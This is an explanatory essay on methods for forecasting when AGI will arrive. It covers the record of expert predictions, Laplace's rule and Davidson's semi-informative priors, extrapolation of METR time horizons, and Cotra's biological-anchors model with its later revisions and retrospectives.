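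Others were more cautious than these enthusiasts. Muehlhauser found that most early publications on AI gave no dates. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually do. John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

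In the earliest known survey, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would have adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50, which meant after 2022. The typical computer scientist was much more cautious than Simon or Minsky. According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive within decades. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field.

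For about 15 years, some of the most prominent AI researchers predicted human-level AI within 20 years, while others disagreed. It is therefore misleading to say that AI researchers have been making this prediction ever since the field began. Muehlhauser thinks that anyone who had spent more than 40 hours studying the field in the 1960s would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, but he admits that this is easier to believe in hindsight.

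### Always twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the most cited study of AI timelines. It uses 95 predictions of human-level AI, made since 1950, from a collection assembled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of AI. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the forecaster's 50% date if there was one and the middle of the range otherwise.

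Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. Experts often disagreed by 50 years. Armstrong and Sotala also found a similar pattern in 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, and concluded that expertise had no visible benefit. Psychologists have found that experts perform best when they quickly learn whether they were right, but people who forecast AGI rarely get that feedback.

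Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts later analyzed the same collection in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* and found almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' age and the number of years they expected to wait.

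The evidence that experts tend to say "15 to 25 years" is weaker. About two thirds of them gave some other answer, and Armstrong and Sotala themselves call the pattern weak evidence. The comparison with failed predictions is weaker still, because a prediction can only have failed if its date has passed. A prediction made in 1970 for 2050 could not have been among the 15 failed predictions.

The collection was also narrow. Muehlhauser examined a version with 65 forecasts and found that 46 came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Only three forecasts were made between 1971 and 1992. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* gives two reasons to expect published dates to be too early. People who expect AI soon have more reason to say so in public, and optimists are more likely to become AI researchers.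 AI Impacts thinks such biases could make the dates decades too early.

A forecaster can reasonably give the same answer year after year. If AGI had a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median forecast would remain 20 years away until it arrived. The record of past forecasts counts against anyone who was confident of a date that has passed, but it provides little evidence about people who gave 20 years as a rough median.

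Experts may be better at judging which abilities will come first. Levermore (2023) checked AI researchers' forecasts of particular milestones from a 2016 survey. Text generation and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. Levermore still thought the results slightly favoured the view that the experts generally knew which areas would progress fastest.

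Some forecasts in the collection assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power. Armstrong and Sotala object that this treats AI as a matter of grind, meaning steady work and money, when it may also need insight. They add that such forecasters often gave no reason to think grind would be enough. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come. They give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and note that mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved.

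Until AGI arrives, every AGI forecast that comes due will fail, so we cannot tell from the record which methods work. Sarma and colleagues list this lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field. One response is to set aside opinions about AI and base the forecast on how long people have been trying to build it.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day and that, before the first day, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Each sunrise makes the higher values more plausible. The probability of another sunrise is the average of all the values, weighted by their plausibility, which works out to (*N* + 1) / (*N* + 2). This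 is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

The same rule also applies to something that has never happened. People usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as a failed attempt to build AGI, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failures is 1 / (*n* + 2). After 70 failures, that is 1/72, or 1.4%.

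Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, identifies two problems with this rule. In 1956, with no failures yet, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Nobody should expect an ambitious research project to succeed so quickly. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. If each month counts as an attempt, the chance within the first ten years rises to 99%.

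### A more realistic starting point

Davidson, who was also at Open Philanthropy, replaced Laplace's 50% with a first-trial probability, *f*, which is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. It represents how hard AGI would have seemed before anybody tried to build it. In Davidson's preferred version, the chance of success after *n* failures is

1 / (*n* + 1/*f*).

If *f* is 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. If *f* is much smaller, AGI starts out unlikely and a few decades of failure change the estimate only slightly. The full method also lets the forecaster choose how quickly failures should lower the estimate, but Davidson found that reasonable choices made little difference.

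To find the chance of success within the next *m* years, multiply together the chances of failing in each year and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

*m* / (*n* + 1/*f* + *m* − 1).

After 70 failures, Laplace's starting point gives a chance of 10 / (70 + 2 + 9), or about 12%, that AGI arrives in the next ten years. Davidson's central value for *f*, 1/300, gives 10 / (70 + 300 + 9), or about 2.6%. The table also shows the chance each starting point would have given in 1956 of AGI arriving within 70 years.

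| First-trial probability | Chance within the first 70 years | Chance within the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 99% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 41% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 19% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 6.5% | 0.9% |

Someone who started with *f* = 1/2 should have been 99% sure of seeing AGI by now, so its absence is strong evidence against that starting point. If they had started with 1/300, its absence should not surprise them, and 70 years of failure would lower their chance for the coming year only from 1/300 to 1/370. On this calculation, a very low estimate today mostly reflects a prior belief that AGI would take centuries, rather than the decades of failed work that sceptics sometimes cite as evidence that it is far off.

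The result therefore depends on *f*, which Davidson chose by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do. Davidson listed 11 major achievements of science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, Davidson used a more conservative figure, a 25% chance of success in a century, which corresponds to *f* = 1/300. Notable mathematical conjectures suggested a higher value, since mathematicians have solved about one in 170 of the open ones each year. Technologies that transformed work and society are rarer, and suggested that *f* should be below 1/130.

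Davidson describes all these arguments as fairly weak and favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. Across that range, the ten-year chance in the table varies by a factor of six. The calculation is exact, but choosing what to compare AGI with is a matter of judgement. AGI resembles a mathematical conjecture in some ways and an industrial revolution in others, and no rule determines which resemblance matters more.

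The starting date matters less. Some might begin counting in 2000, when, by one rough estimate, computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. That leaves 26 years without success instead of 70, but with *f* = 1/300 the chance of success in the next decade rises only from 2.6% to 3%.

### Counting effort instead of years

Counting each year as one attempt to build AGI is odd, because the field had far more researchers and computing power in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions. In one, an attempt is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. In the other, it is a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) notes that the second definition treats computing power as a main driver of progress.

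If each 1% increase in computing power counts as one attempt, rapid growth puts many attempts in the near future. A year in which computing power doubles contains about 70 attempts, while a year in which it grows by 4% contains about four.

Suppose, as an invented example, that computing power went through 1,000 of these increases in the past 70 years and will go through 500 more in the next ten. If each increase counts as a trial, someone who thought in 1956 that AGI had a 19% chance of arriving within 70 years, as in the table's third row, would need a first-trial probability of about 1/4,270. The chance of success in the next 500 trials is then 500 / (1,000 + 4,270 + 499), or 8.7%, compared with 2.6% when each year counts as a trial. The estimate is higher because the next ten years contain half as many trials as the field's whole history, rather than a seventh as many.

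In 2021, Davidson estimated the chance of AGI by 2036. The central estimate was 4% when counting years, 8% when counting researchers' time and 15% when counting computing power. With less favourable inputs, all three figures were between 1% and 2%. With a high first-trial probability and a starting date of 2000, counting computing power gave 28%. After combining the three ways of counting and giving some weight to AGI being impossible, Davidson estimated 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

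These higher figures depend on growth continuing. If investors stop paying for larger systems, there are no new attempts and the chance falls, even as years pass. The method also treats every 1% increase as equally likely to succeed, whether systems at the time can barely play draughts or can write most of a company's code.

### When direct evidence takes over

Davidson compares the forecaster to someone who went into isolation in 1956 and hears once a year how much effort has gone into AI and whether AGI has arrived. Davidson chose the word "semi-informative" because such a person knows nothing about what AI can do, and meant the result as a prior, an estimate made before looking at other evidence and revised afterwards.

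Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying its odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if AGI were coming within the period than if it were not. The 12% and 2.6% in the table are odds of about 1 to 7 and 1 to 37. A likelihood ratio of 10 raises them to 58% and 21%, so the choice of prior still matters a great deal. A ratio of 1,000 raises them to 99% and 96%, a difference too small to matter for most purposes.

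Direct evidence can also lower the estimate. In 2021 Davidson thought the method's probabilities of AGI in the next few years were too high, because the best AI systems were not nearly that capable.

The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts gave roughly even odds that TED-AI, a milestone similar to Davidson's AGI, would arrive before 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. Counting by years with *f* = 1/300 gives a probability of 1/370 for a single year. To move from 1/370 to even odds, a forecaster must think the current evidence about AI is 369 times as likely if AGI is a year away as if it is not. Counting by computing power gives a higher starting probability, so the ratio needed is smaller.

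Once Fermi could measure how close his pile was to a chain reaction, he no longer needed statistics on how long inventions usually take. AI researchers have no comparable measurement for AGI, so forecasters who agree on the prior can still disagree about how much the latest systems should change their estimates.

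## Extending trends in what AI can do

The time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025, is the closest thing AI has to Fermi's neutron readings. It is the length of task that an AI completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Forecasters plot it against the date and extend the line to see when it will reach the length they think AGI requires. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

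### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can score the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

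METR then runs the AI six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon is the time a person would need, and the AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A task counts as long only if it is hard to divide, so METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

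### The record so far

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. They thought growth might have sped up since 2024. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

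*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if they double every seven months. Growth from 110 minutes to 27 hours in the 19 months after o3's release implies a slower doubling time of 4.9 months, but the two horizons were measured on different tasks and are not strictly comparable.

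A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability at the same time, so it can compare models that took different tests. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 received a record score of 174, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), this index also shows the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic.

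The index is useful for comparing rates of progress, but it cannot give a date for AGI unless someone knows what AGI would score. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, adds that no measure of AI has units of constant size, as a thermometer does. A rise from 160 to 170 on the index may not be the same improvement as one from 130 to 140. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) argues that time horizons have the same problem, because going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time in METR's measurements therefore may not mean that AI is improving at a steady rate.

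### From a trend to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at the same pace, then

time left = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon).

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. A target of 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year, is 74 times the current 27 hours. Reaching it takes 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

| Target horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
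|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| 6,000 hours (three working years) | 7.8 | 28 months | 55 months |
| 200,000 hours (100 working years) | 12.9 | 46 months | 90 months |

Counting from November 2026, the targets of one and three working years would be reached between autumn 2028 and mid-2031 if the trends hold. Tripling the target adds only 1.6 doublings, which take six months on the faster trend and 11 months on the slower one. Switching from the faster trend to the slower one nearly doubles the wait for every target. But forecasters can reasonably disagree about the target by much more than a factor of three, and on the faster trend, the dates in the first and last rows are three years apart.

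Kwa and colleagues predicted in 2025 that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. If the time horizon started at o3's 110 minutes and doubled every seven months, it would reach 167 hours, about a month of work, in early 2029. Using the figures from November 2026, it would reach that length in about September 2027.

The seven-month trend is based on a longer record, but much of that record comes from models that worked quite differently from today's. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of the training budget. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing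 spending. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

### How quickly trend forecasts go wrong

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend forecasts on the costs of 53 technologies. From earlier points in each record, they extended the trend using only the data available by then and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, because each year starts from wherever the last one ended. Suppose a forecaster estimates the steady amount from *m* past years and extends it *τ* years ahead, and each shock has variance *K*². The future shocks contribute *τK*² to the variance of the forecast's error. The estimated trend is also slightly wrong, with variance *K*²/*m*, and extending it for *τ* years multiplies that variance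 by *τ*². The total is

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The typical error is the square root of this. Suppose, as an invented example, that time horizons follow the same model and a typical yearly shock is one doubling. With a seven-year record, the typical error is 1.6 doublings two years ahead and 2.5 doublings four years ahead. With a two-year record, the errors are 2 and 3.5 doublings. Using only the recent, faster trend may give a more relevant estimate, but it also gives a less certain one. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of two doublings moves the date by about seven months.

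Farmer and Lafond found that good and bad years tend to come in runs, so they extended the model to allow for this, and it fitted the errors well. Some trends broke, but not often or severely enough to make forecasting useless. For example, Farmer and Lafond estimated that solar panels had only about a 5% chance of costing as much in 2030 as in 2013.

This is good evidence that extending a technological trend can work, but weaker evidence that extending the trend in time horizons will. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, which have a stable unit, whereas METR has changed its tasks as AI improved. Farmer and Lafond's formula also covers only the error in the trend, not the error from choosing the wrong target to forecast.

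### Too few long tasks

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks and increased the number that took people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR (2026) noted in March that none was longer than 30 hours. When an AI can do most of the longest tasks, few tasks remain that can show where its limit is. Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, enough to move a forecast date by 13 months on the faster trend and 25 months on the slower one. METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

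The tasks METR added in November extend the range, but Hamza Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the times humans take on them are mostly estimates. Few people will spend weeks on a task just to be timed.

Errors in the human completion times may affect the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in those times and for attempts in which people failed. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, all the horizons double but the doubling time stays the same.

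A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so it moves the date by four to eight months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If METR did, the longest tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true trend would be faster than the measured one.

### Work that is easy to check

An AI can have very different horizons on different kinds of work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026), Greenblatt estimated that public models already had a 50% horizon of somewhere between a month and several years on software tasks that need few new ideas and can be checked easily and with few resources. That was about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected it to be about four times as long.

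Greenblatt thinks this is because an AI can write tests for such a task, use them to find its mistakes, and keep changing its program until the tests pass. He gave AI agents two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 working years, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a difficult AI research task that required choosing good ideas, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. He also guessed that horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

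A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or nearly 16 months on the faster trend. The gap matters more for the choice of target. Some AI may already have passed 2,000 hours on the tasks that are easiest to check, yet Greenblatt put the chance of AI research being fully automated by the end of 2028 at slightly less than 30%.

### Half the time or four times in five

Many employers would not accept a worker who failed half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the length of task at which the AI succeeds four times in five. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper, the 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as the 50% ones but had grown at about the same rate. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), calculated that AI would reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about two doublings of the horizon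 after reaching 50%. Two doublings took 14 months then and take about seven at the current pace.

Higher reliability is much further away. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, then *β* in METR's curve is about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about five hours, a 90% horizon of about two hours and a 99% horizon of about eight minutes. Raising the 99% horizon to 27 hours would take 7.7 doublings, or 28 months on the faster trend. The eight-minute figure is extrapolated from the curve, and a different curve would give a different figure. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. In the March note, METR found that reasonable alternative curves could double the 80% horizons of recent models and lower the 50% horizons by up to 35%.

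The companies' own records suggest that AI does worse on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's coding agents perform on internal research tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

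Fitting a logistic curve to each month's two rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far below METR's 27 hours, but the increase implies a doubling every five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth. This is a rough calculation from four numbers, but it shows that the same records can support opposite conclusions about the speed of progress.

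In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares the 80% figures with horizons that others had inferred from the Epoch index. He finds those inferred horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and he thinks the gap is growing. One objection is that some of the tasks staff give to AI may be impossible. If a tenth of them were, even a perfect worker would succeed only 90% of the time, and a real worker's 80% horizon would look very short.

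If AI improves as fast on ordinary work as on METR's tasks, a 33-fold gap between the two equals five doublings and delays the date by 18 months on the faster trend. If the gap keeps growing, METR's trend can't be used to predict when ordinary work will be automated. METR has found similar exponential growth in several other fields, even though their horizons differ. This is evidence for a stable gap, but those fields also had benchmarks, so Naam's worry about ordinary work remains.

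### Faster than exponential growth

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Greenblatt expects later doublings to be easier, at least on work that is easy to check. A person who can manage a two-year project does not need many new skills to manage a four-year one. Likewise, an AI that could reliably notice and correct its own mistakes might keep working indefinitely, so its horizon would have no limit.

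Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The first *n* doublings then take 36 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. The horizon reaches 2,000 hours in 17 months, instead of 22 with a constant doubling time, and 6,000 hours in 20 months instead of 28. Infinitely many doublings take only 36 months. This can be read as the time until task length stops being an obstacle, though no AI will do an infinitely long task.

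METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. The doubling time has since fallen, which could mean that growth is faster than exponential, or that companies found one better way of training and then continued at a new steady pace. These possibilities are hard to distinguish with a few years of data, but they lead to very different dates for the longest targets. *AI 2027* assumed that growth would accelerate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%.

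### Whether any horizon is long enough

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an experienced employee. The tasks cover only a few fields. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and doing work that a computer cannot score. These limits would also apply to a longer horizon. A 2,000-hour task of METR's kind is a year's work that a new freelancer could do from written instructions, and few jobs consist of such work.

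The required horizon could also be shorter than a year. Companies already divide long projects into pieces that take days or weeks. An AI with a one-month horizon might complete a year-long project if it could plan the pieces and check that they fit together, but that planning may be the hard part.

People also fail more often at longer tasks, so full automation requires an AI that does at least as well as people at every length and on every kind of work, not one that never fails. METR's November report includes a few tasks that test judgement, such as designing an evaluation for METR's own research. Faisal reports that METR's staff thought none of the AIs' designs were good enough to use. The best was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

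## Estimating dates from computing power

Some forecasters use time horizons, which describe what finished AI systems can do. Others start from the inputs, mainly the computation needed to train a model. If they knew how much computation AGI requires, they could work out when a company will be able to afford it. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. The date she gave now looks decades too late, but later forecasters have kept much of the forecast's structure.

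### Biological anchors

*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when an AI project could first afford to train a transformative model, meaning a single model whose copies would together count as transformative AI. Cotra described the estimates as "very much in flux". She measures computation in arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took roughly 10²³ operations.

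Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. There are several defensible answers, which Cotra called biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the central estimate for each anchor, assuming 2020 algorithms, and the weight Cotra put on that anchor.

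| Anchor | Basis of the comparison | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that needs up to 17 minutes of experience per lesson | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per lesson | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
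| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per lesson | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% allowed for the possibility that all the anchors were far too low.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any moment and that the average one computed as much per second as a nematode worm. The lifetime calculation first gave about 10²⁷ operations. Cotra raised this to 10²⁸, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because the lower figure implied that some existing programs had a good chance of already being transformative.

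The three neural network anchors, which have 65% of the weight between them, come from a multiplication:

training computation = operations per second of experience × seconds per lesson × number of lessons.

The figure for operations per second comes from the brain. The number of lessons depends on how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, the network has to learn, because larger networks need more data. Cotra called the seconds per lesson the effective horizon length, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This is about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but Cotra considered values up to a billion seconds and named it as the largest source of uncertainty. METR's time horizon is a different measure, which concerns the tasks a model can complete after training.

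Cotra then forecast how much computation a project could afford. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Together, these trends would make a project's effective budget grow about 2.5 times a year, so each tenfold increase in the computation required adds about 2.6 years. The long-horizon anchor requires 100,000 times as much computation as the short-horizon one, so its date is about 13 years later, or more once spending and prices reach their limits.

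The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the chance, across all the anchors, that a project can afford the required computing power by then. This came to about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### The 2022 revision

Two years later, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved the median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. The main reason was that Cotra no longer assumed a transformative model would have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, including science. Cotra now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since faster research would soon lead to the other abilities. Such a model could also be trained mostly on short tasks.

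Cotra also found that the report had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At 2.6 years per factor of ten, that correction alone moves the estimated date about two and a half years earlier.

However, the 2022 Chinchilla study seemed to imply a later date. It found that the most efficient amount of training data grows in direct proportion to a network's number of parameters, *N*, whereas Cotra had assumed that the data needed grows as *N*^0.8. Cotra's method sets the model's size by comparison with the brain, so more data per parameter meant more computation. One commenter found it odd that a more efficient way to train good models should delay the forecast. The commenter is right if AGI requires a certain level of performance, because Chinchilla reduced the computation needed to reach every level. Cotra's reading holds only if AGI requires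 a network of a certain size, and the brain is weak evidence for that.

### What the forecast got wrong

Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company uses four times as much computation and its algorithms are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, attributes most of the forecast's error to this quantity. It relies on an analysis by John Crox, who compared actual growth with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who had extended the model in 2023. Both had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, because computation grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to become only about 1.3 times as efficient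 each year, and this underestimate explains roughly three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra's main source on algorithms was a study of image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers improve fastest on narrow problems with clear tests. Later research found instead that algorithms improved much faster at the frontier. Matching AlexNet was an easy problem on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress had received the least attention of any part of the model.

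When Crox put the corrected growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten overstates the case when it concludes that the method was sound and one bad input made its forecast wrong. A date of 2030 matches what many forecasters now believe, but AGI has not arrived, so nobody can yet check whether the anchors were close to the computing power it requires. Davidson's version also includes AI speeding up research, which the 2020 model left out. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Cotra's own revision made about five changes, none of which was simply to assume faster progress in algorithms.

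Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic, distrusted the anchors and expected some new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. That has not happened so far, though he was right that 2050 was too late. A criticism from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has held up better. He argued that the model was overconfident because it treated uncertain growth rates as fixed. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates that are now near the middle of the range of forecasts.

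The AI Futures Project still estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder will need, but it bases the estimate on METR's time horizons instead of the brain. This ties the estimate to the performance of real systems, though it also makes it depend on how long a time horizon an Automated Coder must have, which is uncertain.

### Current growth rates

Estimates of algorithmic progress have risen since 2020. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put it at about sixfold a year, twice the figure Crox used. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold gains inside AI companies.

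Anthropic has provided some evidence that algorithms now matter more than the size of the training run. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The company has clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), though a commenter replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Even so, the largest training run Epoch AI had listed by the summer, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Some of the leading models of 2026 therefore needed less than a fifth of the computation used for Grok 4, a 2025 model.

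Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so comparing these figures with them means adjusting for progress since then. If algorithms have improved threefold a year, 10²⁶ operations today are equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ in 2020. If they have improved sixfold a year, the equivalent is about 5 × 10³⁰. Both are above the lifetime anchor, which looks too low unless transformative AI is already here. With training computation growing fourfold a year, a project would reach the medium-horizon anchor in about 2029 if algorithms improve sixfold a year, or about 2032 if they improve threefold. Those dates depend on the anchor being right, but they show why forecasts by this method have changed so much.

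Some evidence suggests that effective compute has recently grown even faster. OpenAI published a measure of how well 13 of its models, before reinforcement learning, predict text from its own code. The models' log-perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, call this a very striking acceleration. But the evidence comes from one company and one dataset, and the curve alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs.

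The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly than it did in 2023, when it grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI. Josh You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown but thinks they may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. The computing power of the total stock of chips has grown faster than that of recent sales, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will eventually fall to the same rate.

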